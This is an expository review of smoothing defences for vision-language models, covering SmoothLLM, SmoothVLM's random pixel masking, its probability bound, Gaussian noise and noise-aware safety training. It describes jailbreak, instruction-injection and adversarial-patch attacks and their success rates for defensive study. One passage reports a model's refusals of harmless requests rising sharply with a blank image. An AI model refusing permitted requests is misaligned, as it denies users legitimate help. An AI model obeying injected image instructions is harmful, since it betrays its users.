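# Smoothing-based defences for vision-language models: what randomised inputs protect and what they cost

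## Attacks on image inputs and the idea of smoothing

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image together with text. Most VLMs in use reply in text, for example by answering a user's question about an uploaded photograph. An attacker who can alter the photograph can often steer the answer, sometimes with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Smoothing is a family of defences against such images. The defender runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the image and combines the answers, hoping that the random changes disrupt the attack but preserve the picture's content.

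In its simplest form, smoothing needs no retraining and works on models whose internals the defender cannot inspect, which explains much of its appeal. But it lowers accuracy and increases computing time, and how well it protects a model depends heavily on the kind of attack.

### From pixels to embeddings

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a text-writing VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder typically cuts the image into square patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a vector. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then refines each vector using information from all the others. The result is a sequence of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what the parts of the image contain.

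LLaVA, an open model that appears in much of the research on smoothing, connects its image encoder to its language model in a very simple way. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the original design, in which a trained matrix W multiplies the encoder's output Z to give H = W · Z. Each vector in H has the same number of dimensions as a word embedding, so the language model can process the image as if it were extra words in the prompt. Later versions replace the matrix with a small neural network, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 576 of these embeddings per image. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This can be written as y = f(x, t), where x is the image, t the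 text prompt and y the answer.

The language model receives the picture only through the image embeddings, so if an attacker shifts them far enough, the rest of the system processes the input as a different picture.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, is also a VLM but writes nothing. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains how the pair can label a picture. The user supplies candidate labels as short texts ("a photo of a dog"), CLIP embeds the image and every label, and the label whose embedding points most nearly in the image's direction wins. With v for the image embedding, u_k for the embedding of label k and τ for a scaling constant called the temperature, the probability of label k is

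$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, u_k)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(\cos(v, u_i)/\tau)}$$

Suppose τ = 0.01 and the image has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat". The model then rates "dog" about 55 times as probable as "cat", but a shift of a few hundredths in the similarities would make "cat" more probable. The original LLaVA also uses CLIP's image encoder, so findings about one kind of model help us understand the other, though the same noise can affect a label and a paragraph of text quite differently.

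### What attackers want and what they change

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) sorts the literature by the attacker's aim. Of the 65 works whose experiments it tabulates, 20 try to make the model's output wrong, 21 try to break its safety rules, 14 try to take over its instructions and 11 corrupt its training, with one work counted twice. Images or video are involved in 58 of the 65. The discussion below does not cover corrupted training, which is a separate problem.

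An attacker who wants a wrong output may accept any error or aim for a specific output chosen in advance. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, altered a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair so that the captioning model BLIP-2 described a pencil drawing of a sports car. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its safety training normally makes it refuse. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single optimised image could do this for a wide range of harmful requests, well beyond the small set of texts used to optimise it. Injection makes the model follow instructions or insert content that the user never asked for. Jain and colleagues describe an attack in which an image triggered tools such as calendar management although the user's text was innocuous.

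A norm-bounded perturbation adds a small change δ that can alter any pixel in the image, but its size must stay within a budget ε. If the budget applies to each pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), ε = 4/255 means that no colour value moves by more than 4 steps out of 255. If it applies to the total Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1000 pixels by 8. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker controls every pixel in a small region and changes nothing outside it, so the attack can be carried out with a printed sticker.

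An attack can combine any of the aims with any of the means. For example, Sun and colleagues rebuilt two existing attacks with an ℓ∞ budget as patches. One brings the input's embedding close to that of a chosen picture, and the other makes chosen harmful text more probable.

A cruder attack also exists, in which the message is plainly visible in the picture as legible text or as recognisable objects and symbols. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tested four such attacks on six frontier VLMs. One, which encodes a request in visual symbols and includes a key for decoding them, succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. These attacks don't depend on exact pixel values, and noise that leaves the picture recognisable also leaves the message recognisable, so there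 is little reason to expect smoothing to help.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Almost every evaluation reports the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. ASR is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model answers correctly.

Suppose a tester attacks 200 images and the undefended model gives the attacker's output on 180 of them, an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. With a defence switched on, the count drops to 12, an ASR of 6%. The tester also asks the model 500 ordinary questions. It answers 400 correctly without the defence and 375 with it, so clean accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. The defence therefore lowers ASR by 84 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur, since the loss of accuracy affects every user.

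When a model's output is free text, another language model, the judge model, usually decides whether an attack succeeded. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used the small model Granite-4.0-micro to compare the descriptions that four open VLMs gave. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the ASR. In *SmoothLLM*, a smoothing defence for text prompts, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that with few copies of the prompt, heavier scrambling sometimes raised the measured ASR. The model was replying that the question consisted of unrelated words and symbols, and several common judges classify such a reply as a jailbreak.

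A low ASR does not mean that the answers are right. A model that responds to every attacked image with nonsense has an ASR near zero, so some studies also measure context recovery, which is how closely the response matches the answer to the original image.

### Why randomness hurts the attack more than the picture

Cohen and colleagues define smoothing for a classifier f, a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

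$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel value, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so the defender draws N noisy copies, runs f on each and takes a vote. If f labels seven out of ten copies "dog" and three "toaster", the answer is "dog".

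Adding noise leaves the attacker's perturbation in every copy. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing does not change the predictions of a linear two-class classifier, whose boundary between labels is a flat plane. When smoothing works on neural networks, it does so because their boundaries are irregular. An optimised image tends to sit in a small region of inputs that produce wrong answers, and most of its noisy copies fall outside that region.

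The attacker adjusts thousands of pixel values jointly, over many steps, until together they push the embedding where the attacker wants it. The effect depends on the combination of values, so adding independent noise to each pixel disrupts it. Recognising a dog in a photograph doesn't depend on such a combination, because the dog's outline, colour and texture each spread over many pixels. The encoder has also learned from huge numbers of pictures with grain, blur and poor light.

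*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives a geometric version of this account for CLIP, with the qualification that the noise must be strong. Clean images map to a broad region of related meanings, and noise moves them locally within it. Attacked images map to separate, narrow regions, and weak noise fails to dislodge them. Against an attack with a budget of 4/255, uniform noise of the same strength gave no effective robustness across eight datasets, whereas noise of 48/255 recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. The stronger noise also reduced accuracy on clean images somewhat, though this loss grew only gradually as noise increased.

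The same pattern appears in models that generate text. Zhao and colleagues found that their altered images still worked as attacks with a little Gaussian noise added, but with more noise the answers went back to describing the original image. *Chain of Attack* (2024) also reports that large noise shifts the output back towards a description of the original image.

These images are fragile because of how attackers have usually built them, though, and they don't have to be. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related weakness in earlier jailbreak images, which overfit the one model used to optimise them and transfer poorly to others. Its attack reduces this problem partly by using image transformations to constrain the pattern during optimisation. An attacker who does this is also, in effect, optimising the image against a randomised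 defence.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Smoothing began with image classifiers. Earlier work had derived guarantees from added noise, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, which gives a certified radius within which no change to the image can alter g's answer. They also tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand kinds of object, and found that more noise lowered accuracy on ordinary images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.50 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

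In 2023 Robey and colleagues applied the idea to text with SmoothLLM. The attacks that motivated it append a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request, but altering 10% of the characters in this suffix could bring the ASR below 1%. The defender does not know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM makes N copies of the whole prompt and separately alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by insertion or replacement. The model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority.

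If each copy independently escapes the jailbreak with probability α, and ties count as safe, the defence succeeds with probability

$$P\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha) \ge N/2\big]$$

Here Bin(N, α) is the number of copies that escape, which follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability α. The defence's chance of success comes to 95% with ten copies and α = 0.7. With α = 0.4 it is 37%, slightly worse than the 40% from a single altered copy. Voting amplifies the more likely outcome for a single copy, so extra copies help only if the alteration defeats the attack more often than not.

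The GCG suffix attack had an ASR of 98.0% on Vicuna, an open chat model, without a defence. SmoothLLM reduced this to 13.9% with two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters swapped, and to below 1% with more than six copies and suitable settings. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters swapped, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack that writes fluent, persuasive prompts. It only halved the ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4, although the reduction was 29-fold on GPT-3.5. This is roughly what one would expect if smoothing disrupts finely tuned character strings but preserves meaning. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis meant to cover any defence of this general type.

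In 2024, Sun and colleagues applied the method to images again with SmoothVLM, which blacks out random pixels in each copy. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returns to Cohen's formula and identifies two obstacles to applying it to a VLM that generates text.

One difficulty with smoothing vision-language models is that they output free text, while voting needs a manageable set of options. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a limit of 50 tokens per answer has about 10^225 possible answers. Ten randomised copies of a dog photograph may well produce ten different sentences, each with one vote. The defender therefore has to group the answers first, for instance into harmful and harmless, into a fixed list of robot commands, or into clusters with the same meaning. A judge model usually does the grouping, so its errors carry over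 to the defence.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. CLIP labels a noisy copy with one pass through its image encoder, while a text-writing VLM has to generate a whole answer for each copy, token by token, even though the user sees only one answer. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. This may be tolerable for a handful of copies, but certificates of the kind that Cohen and colleagues introduced normally take 10,000 to 100,000 copies per image. At three seconds per answer, even 10,000 copies take more than eight hours of generation.

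## Masking random pixels against adversarial patches

Sun and colleagues designed SmoothVLM, the image version of SmoothLLM, for VLMs that generate text, and tested it only against adversarial patches. They consider patches the most realistic threat and a more pressing one than small perturbations spread over a whole picture, which they argue image-generating diffusion models can already clean up.

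### The patch and three ways to disturb it

In the threat model, the attacker can see the model's internals and covers part of an image I with a patch P of m × n pixels. The two attacks are those described earlier. Jailbreak in Pieces (JIP) steers the image's embedding, while Visual Adversarial Examples (VAE) targets harmful text directly. Either attack counts as successful if a judge model classifies the answer as synonymous with the attacker's target text.

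Before building a defence, Sun and colleagues tested whether random changes to the patch would break these attacks. They took 300 images from successful attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B, so the ASR started at 100%, and altered a share of the pixels inside the patch in three ways. Masking turns the chosen pixels black, swapping interchanges each pixel's red, green and blue values, and replacing gives each pixel a random colour.

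Masking worked most consistently and reduced the attack success rate to about 5% once it covered enough of the patch. Swapping was the weakest of the three methods in the later experiments, probably because it preserves much of the pattern. For example, a grey pixel has three equal colour values, so swapping them leaves the pixel unchanged.

Blacking out a few pixels at random can disable an adversarial patch even when most of the patch's pixels keep their colours. The image encoder reads the picture in small squares, and random masking reaches all of them. If the squares are 16 by 16 pixels, masking 10% of the pixels blacks out about 26 of the 256 in each square. This changes every embedding that the patch contributes a little, which matters because the attacker tuned those embeddings jointly.

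### From masked copies to one answer

In the preliminary test the defender knew where the patch was. A real defender does not, so SmoothVLM masks the whole image:

1. It makes N copies of the image and blacks out a random share p of the pixels in each, independently of the other copies.
2. The VLM answers every copy.
3. A judge model compares each answer with the attacker's target text and marks it as a match or a non-match.
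4. SmoothVLM takes the more common mark and returns a randomly chosen answer that carries it.

SmoothVLM gives the user one of the majority answers, whether or not they match the attacker's target, and has no step that refuses or raises an alarm. If six of ten answers match, the user receives one of those six, even though the judge has identified all of them as the attacker's text.

The pseudocode counts a tie between masked copies as a successful attack and gives the user the attacker's text, whereas the formal definition and the probability bound count it as a successful defence. An odd number of copies would prevent ties, but the experiments use 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If two copies each defeat the attack independently with probability 0.9, they disagree 18% of the time, so the attack success rate is 19% under the pseudocode's rule and 1% under the formal definition.

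### Results on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4

The main experiments masked 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the image, again on 300 attacks that had succeeded against the model being tested, with the language model Vicuna-30B as judge. On LLaVA-1.5, the ASR fell as Sun and colleagues masked more of the image or used more copies. Masking 5% was clearly less effective than masking more, especially with few copies, but adding copies still helped a lot. With ten copies, the ASR was below 5% for both JIP and VAE, and with enough masking it was close to zero.

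MiniGPT-4, another open text-writing VLM, showed the same trends, but its ASR fell less at the same settings. With the defence, the reported ASR across the two models ranges from 0% to 5.0%. Using ten copies took less than a minute per image.

The same method also worked against two patches in one image. Across 300 such attacks, the ASR fell as the number of copies increased for masking, swapping and replacing. The effect of masking strength is less clear, because the paper states in one sentence both that the ASR rises with the perturbation percentage and that larger perturbations improve the defence. One of these claims is presumably a mistake.

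Every test image had already fooled the model, so these figures are the share of working attacks that survive the defence. The share of all attempted attacks would be lower. The defence is also credited with a success whenever the answer differs from the attacker's target, even if that answer is wrong. In a separate recovery test, the answers regained the meaning of the original in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases.

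### The probability bound

Sun and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the defence succeeds. It rests on a property that they call q-instability. A patch of mn pixels is q-unstable with probability error ε if changing at least ⌈qmn⌉ of its pixels by masking defeats the attack with probability at least 1 − ε. Here q is a property of the patch, while p is the share of the image that the defender chooses to mask. (The plots of the experiments use q for the defender's share as well, which makes the paper easy to misread.)

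Masking random pixels across the whole image also removes pixels outside the patch. This could help the attacker, for instance by weakening the rest of the scene so that the patch dominates. The bound includes a second error term, μ, for this effect, and assumes that the extra masking lowers the chance of a successful defence by at most μ.

Let α be the probability that a single masked copy defeats the attack. The number of masked pixels that land on the patch follows a binomial distribution with mn trials and probability p. Sometimes at least ⌈qmn⌉ of them land there, and then the copy defeats the attack with probability at least 1 − ε − μ. When fewer land there, the attack may still fail, but the proof gives the defender no credit for that. So

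$$\alpha \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon-\mu)\; P\big[\mathrm{Bin}(mn,\,p) \ge \lceil qmn \rceil\big]$$

The vote then works as in SmoothLLM, and the same binomial formula gives the defence success probability (DSP), which is the chance that at least half of the N copies defeat the attack:

$$\mathrm{DSP} = P\big[\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha) \ge N/2\big]$$

This probability increases with α, so putting in the lower bound for α gives a lower bound for the DSP.

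Take a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, which covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, and suppose that q = 10% and ε = μ = 0.05. A copy then counts only if at least 250 of the patch's 2,500 pixels are black. With ten copies the bound comes out as follows:

| Masked share p | Chance of at least 250 masked pixels in the patch | α at least | DSP bound, tie counts as defended | DSP bound, tie counts as attacked |
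|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 5% | 0.04 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10% | 51% | 0.46 | 52% | 28% |
| 11% | 95% | 0.85 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 12% | 99.9% | 0.90 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

The bound rises from zero to nearly one as the masking rate p increases by two percentage points. In a patch this large, the masked share hardly varies from copy to copy, so the bound depends almost entirely on whether p exceeds q. Choosing p is therefore easy if the defender knows q, but the defender has to measure q in experiments on actual patches.

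Adding copies does not help when p is slightly too low. At p = 10%, α may be as low as 0.46, and doubling the number of copies to 20 lowers the bound from 52% to about 44%. The bound is also weaker for small patches, because the fraction of their pixels that is masked varies more. For a 10 × 10 patch at p = 12%, the chance that enough pixels are masked is only 77%, and the bound with ten copies is about 95%, compared with 99.98% for the larger patch.

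This formula keeps ε and μ fixed as p grows, so it doesn't account for any downside of heavier masking. In practice, μ probably depends on p, since blacking out more of the scene leaves the model with less evidence to counter the patch.

### An instability measured on known attacks

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM a certifiable defence, but this is a much weaker kind of certificate than the one Cohen and colleagues proved for image classifiers. Cohen's guarantee covers every perturbation below a given size, no matter how the attacker found it, whereas the SmoothVLM bound covers only q-unstable patches. The evidence that patches are q-unstable comes from running particular attacks. If someone finds a patch that survives masking, the bound is still mathematically correct but doesn't apply to that patch.

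Even for the attacks in the experiments, an ASR of 5% is not quite the ε that the bound needs. There is some sampling error, since 15 survivors out of 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 8%, but the larger problem is that the ASR is an average over patches, while ε is defined for each patch. If every patch survives 5% of random masks, ten copies give the attacker a majority less than once in ten thousand attempts. If instead 5% of patches survive every mask and the rest survive none, the average is the same, but voting does not stop the patches that survive, and the ASR stays at 5% however many copies the defender uses. The tested patches probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since the measured ASR fell as the number of copies rose.

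Robey and colleagues' certificate for SmoothLLM relies on a stricter version of the same assumption, that an attack suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using attacks built from 500 malicious prompts. The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not reach zero. For the GCG attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3% when the changes are scattered at random. They therefore allow a probability ε that the attack still succeeds, as SmoothVLM did, and read its value off the curve. Six scattered changes are enough for ε = 0.05. They expect sturdier attacks such as PAIR to need more, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

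*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests an adaptive attacker in a different setting, using a patch that works across many images against VLMs that read infrared pictures. Without a defence, the patch's ASR was 94.33%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, reduced this to 15.33%, but it rose back to 78.00% after the attacker re-optimised the patch against the hardened model. Adversarial training is not smoothing, so the numbers do not carry over, but the result shows that a low ASR on existing patches may be a poor guide to the ASR on patches optimised against the defence. Sun and colleagues ran their own adaptive attack, which failed, but the strength of that evidence depends on how strong the attack was.

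SmoothVLM also uses an empty text prompt in all its definitions and its bound. Users of a VLM normally ask a question, which could change how much of the patch's influence remains after masking. For example, a question about an object right next to the patch draws more attention to that area than a request for a general description does. To rely on the bound, a defender would need to measure q, ε and μ again with realistic questions.

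### A vote that needs the attacker's target

The judge in step 3 decides whether an answer means the same as the attacker's target text. Experimenters have this text because they chose it, but a deployed defender doesn't. A deployed system therefore can't run the published algorithm as written, so it can't hold the vote that the DSP describes.

A defender who did know the target could block it by comparing it with a single answer, and would need the ten copies only to find a better answer to return. So a practical version of SmoothVLM needs a judge that checks something else, for example whether an answer is harmful, as Seferis and colleagues propose. But that judge would miss an attack that makes the model report a stop sign that isn't there, because the sentence itself is harmless.

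### Later tests on newer models

SmoothVLM works in some form without the target text. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reimplements it as a baseline for a new defence. In this version of SmoothVLM, a judge compares each masked copy's caption with the caption of the unmasked input. The experiments used ten copies, Gemma-3-27B as the judge and 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO. The attacks slightly perturbed the whole image instead of adding a patch. MixAttack and MF-ii (the attack by Zhao and colleagues) use the vision encoder's parameters, while M-Attack works without access to the target model.

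They scored each caption by its similarity to a human-written one, on a scale where undamaged captions reach about 0.7. The table gives the score without a defence and then with SmoothVLM:

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-v2 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 → 0.713 | 0.703 → 0.680 | 0.723 → 0.702 |
| MF-ii | 0.268 → 0.679 | 0.217 → 0.663 | 0.534 → 0.667 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 → 0.653 | 0.305 → 0.651 | 0.565 → 0.660 |
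| M-Attack | 0.360 → 0.667 | 0.261 → 0.622 | 0.484 → 0.668 |

Masking restored 60% to 92% of the similarity that the attacks had removed. It restored the smallest shares on Qwen3-VL, the most recent of the three models, though the attacks had also done less damage there. Stronger attacks did more damage despite the masking. When Kadvil and colleagues tripled the perturbation budget of MixAttack on LLaVA, the score under SmoothVLM dropped from 0.683 to 0.616.

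These results are better than one might have expected, because Sun and colleagues list norm-bounded perturbations as a weakness of SmoothVLM. However, they were concerned with attackers who optimise the perturbation against the masking, and none of the three attacks in the later test did that. The replication therefore extends SmoothVLM's success to another type of non-adaptive attack, but does not test whether it withstands adaptive ones.

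Nobody seems to have run a comparable replication with patches on newer models yet. The nearest evidence comes from *PhysPatch*, in which Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) attack multimodal models used as a car's perception system. They design a patch to make the model report a stop sign. It covers about 1% of a street photograph, and they limit its colour changes to 16/255 to keep it inconspicuous, so the attacker has less freedom than in Sun's threat model. They optimise the patch on several versions of CLIP, over many random crops and transformations, and then test it on models they treat as black boxes.

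Across 992 scenes, the patch succeeded 40.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 25.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-4o as judge. Under a defence that Guo and colleagues describe only as "Gaussian", the rates were 38.5%, 24.9% and 12.0%. With JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, they were 33.9%, 24.2% and 11.8%.

So this patch kept most of its strength under both defences. But neither defence blacks out random pixels, which may well weaken the patch more, so these rates don't show how well SmoothVLM would work against it. On GPT-4o, the patch kept about 84% of its original success rate after JPEG compression. If it kept as much after masking, ε for such a patch would be around 0.84 instead of 0.05, and the bound on α would fall below 0.16, far too low for a majority vote to help.

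## Gaussian noise on pixels and on embeddings

Sun and colleagues designed their masking for patches, whereas Gaussian noise is the usual choice against norm-bounded perturbations. A defender can add the noise to the pixels or to the embeddings. Both can weaken an attack, but noise on pixels can also make a model more likely to write harmful text, a side effect that tests on image classifiers could not reveal.

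### What noise does to a perturbation and to the picture

An attacker who changes every value in a 224 × 224 RGB image by the full budget of 16/255, with values scaled from 0 to 1, adds a perturbation δ with a Euclidean length of about 24. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 is longer, about 39, but it is spread over 150,528 independent directions. It moves the image only about 0.1 along the direction of δ, so it cancels almost none of the perturbation. If the noise helps, it does so by changing how the encoder responds to δ.

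Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, calculate how much noise is certain to outweigh a perturbation when a model such as CLIP chooses among fixed labels. Suppose that with noise added, the clean image gets its correct label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂. Their theorem, which is essentially Cohen's certificate turned around, guarantees that the correct label also wins on the attacked image if

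$$\sigma \ge \frac{2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, σ has to be about 0.78 times the length of δ. For the perturbation above this means σ ≈ 19, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No picture would survive that. Even a full-budget perturbation of 2/255 would need σ ≈ 2.4.

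The guarantee therefore covers only much smaller changes. Noise of 0.1 or 0.2 often works in practice because attackers' images are fragile, as Malik and colleagues found for CLIP, not because of the theorem.

At σ = 0.1, the noise shifts about two thirds of the colour values by less than 26 steps out of 255, and the picture looks grainy. Averaging over a square of 16 × 16 pixels reduces the noise to a sixteenth of its size, so broad shapes and colours survive. Thin lines and small print probably suffer most because they cover fewer pixels to average over.

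The measured losses are less regular. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, tested the open text-writing model InternVL2-8B with noise at σ = 0.1 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about images. Its overall score fell from 59.9 to 54.4. Its mathematics score fell by 11.9 points and spatial reasoning by 8.6, but text reading fell by only 5.1, less than the 6.4 for general recognition. MiniGPT-4-13B read text slightly better with noise.

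### More toxic answers from noise alone

Wang and colleagues then tested safety with a challenging set of 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that tend to draw offensive continuations. They paired the prompts with an image and counted an answer as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it above 0.5 on any kind of toxicity, such as profanity or threats. They call the share of toxic answers an attack success rate, but "toxicity rate" is clearer because a clean or merely noisy image is not an attack. The rate measures refusals only indirectly, because the model can also avoid toxicity by continuing the text politely.

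Noise at σ = 0.1 raised the toxicity rate from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4-13B, from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2-8B and from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The increase on LLaVA is weak evidence by itself, since MiniGPT-4's clean rate already has a reported uncertainty of 1.6 points either way. (The paper also lists MiniGPT-4's 44.1% under a noise level of 30/255, or 0.12, so the exact σ is unclear.)

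Four somewhat newer models showed the same pattern:

| Model | No noise | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.20 | σ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4% | 46.4% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| Ivy-VLM-3B | 29.9% | 35.5% | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 46.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |

The rate rises at every step in all four, though by very different amounts. On MiniGPT-4 it levelled off, reaching 46.3% at σ = 0.20 and then falling to 44.1% at σ = 0.29.

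This matters for smoothing because every copy is noisy. If MiniGPT-4 writes toxic text for 44% of prompts when it is given a noisy but harmless picture, then even if the noise completely defeated an attack, the model would still write toxic text for about 44% of prompts on a single copy, not 35%. A vote across copies would then help only on prompts where toxic answers are in the minority.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that models trained mainly on clean images have not learned to behave safely on noisy ones. This is plausible, but in the inequality they offer as support, noise increases the mismatch between the model's answer and a harmful target text, which would make the harmful text less likely, not more. Their training experiments, described below, are better evidence.

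Noise may not have the same effect on every model. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a blank white image to text requests and found large effects in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of sensitive but harmless requests rose from 12% to 63%, while its harmful answers on a matched set of harmful requests fell from 18% to 0%. On the open model Pixtral-12B, harmful answers rose from 48% to 81%. A blank image is not Gaussian noise, but if it can shift refusals in either direction, results from seven open models of at most 13 billion parameters are weak evidence of how other models would respond to noise. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) also reports that small changes to an image can trigger refusals of harmless requests.

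### Safety training with noisy images

An obvious remedy is to train the model on noisy inputs. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020) already used this as a simple baseline, with Gaussian noise on the image and word embeddings. Wang and colleagues combined noise with safety training in a dataset called Robust-VLGuard, which has three parts:

- 4,467 general instructions on topics such as charts, spatial relations and world knowledge, with detailed answers from GPT-4V to keep the model helpful.
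- 1,000 safety examples from an earlier dataset, VLGuard, in which the image and the text belong together.
- 1,000 safety examples written for text-only models. Half of them come with a randomly chosen photograph and half with no image.

The dataset includes unrelated photographs because an attacker's image often has nothing to do with the harmful request. The toxicity test also pairs text prompts with an unrelated image, so it probably favours this dataset somewhat.

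During training, 70% of the images receive noise, with σ drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.15. The training adjusts only the image encoder, plus the layer that connects it to the language model in MiniGPT-4. It uses LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and takes about three hours on one A100 graphics processor.

The table compares the original models with versions trained on VLGuard and on Robust-VLGuard. Low toxicity and high MM-Vet scores are better.

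| Model | Safety training | Toxicity, clean image | Toxicity, noisy image | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | none | 50.5% | 57.2% | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| | VLGuard | 27.7% | 39.9% | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 29.9% | 34.5% | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 57.7% | 60.1% | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| | VLGuard | 50.3% | 52.3% | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 43.6% | 42.3% | 30.3 | 29.8 |
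| MiniGPT-4-13B | none | 34.8% | 44.1% | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| | VLGuard | 41.3% | 43.7% | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 16.0% | 16.5% | 26.9 | 27.3 |

The results for InternVL2 fit the conjecture about clean training images. Training on VLGuard nearly halved the model's toxicity rate on clean images, but noise then raised the rate by 12 points, more than it had in the original model. After training on Robust-VLGuard, noise raised the rate by less than 5 points. Helpfulness on clean images fell by 3.7 points with Robust-VLGuard, compared with 17.0 with VLGuard.

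However, Robust-VLGuard also adds the unrelated photographs and the longer answers, so comparing the two datasets does not show how much of the improvement comes from the noise. A fairer test would train on Robust-VLGuard without the noise.

The training also did little against optimised images, so tolerance of random noise evidently does not carry over to optimised noise. With a perturbation budget of 32/255, the toxicity rate after Robust-VLGuard was 62.5% on LLaVA and 53.7% on MiniGPT-4, a few points below the original models. On InternVL2 it rose from 65.0% to 70.6%.

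### DiffPure-VLM

Wang and colleagues therefore process the image before the model sees it. They use DiffPure, a defence that other researchers developed for image classifiers in 2022. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The full pipeline, DiffPure-VLM, works as follows:

1. Resize the image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size that the diffusion model needs.
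2. Add Gaussian noise equivalent to t* steps of the diffusion process, usually between 50 and 150.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards for the same number of steps to remove the noise.
4. Give the result to a VLM trained on Robust-VLGuard.

Step 2 turns the image x into

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

where η is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. On the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, 50 steps amount to noise of roughly 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 150 steps to roughly 0.26. The pipeline is randomised but involves no vote, because the VLM answers a single purified copy.

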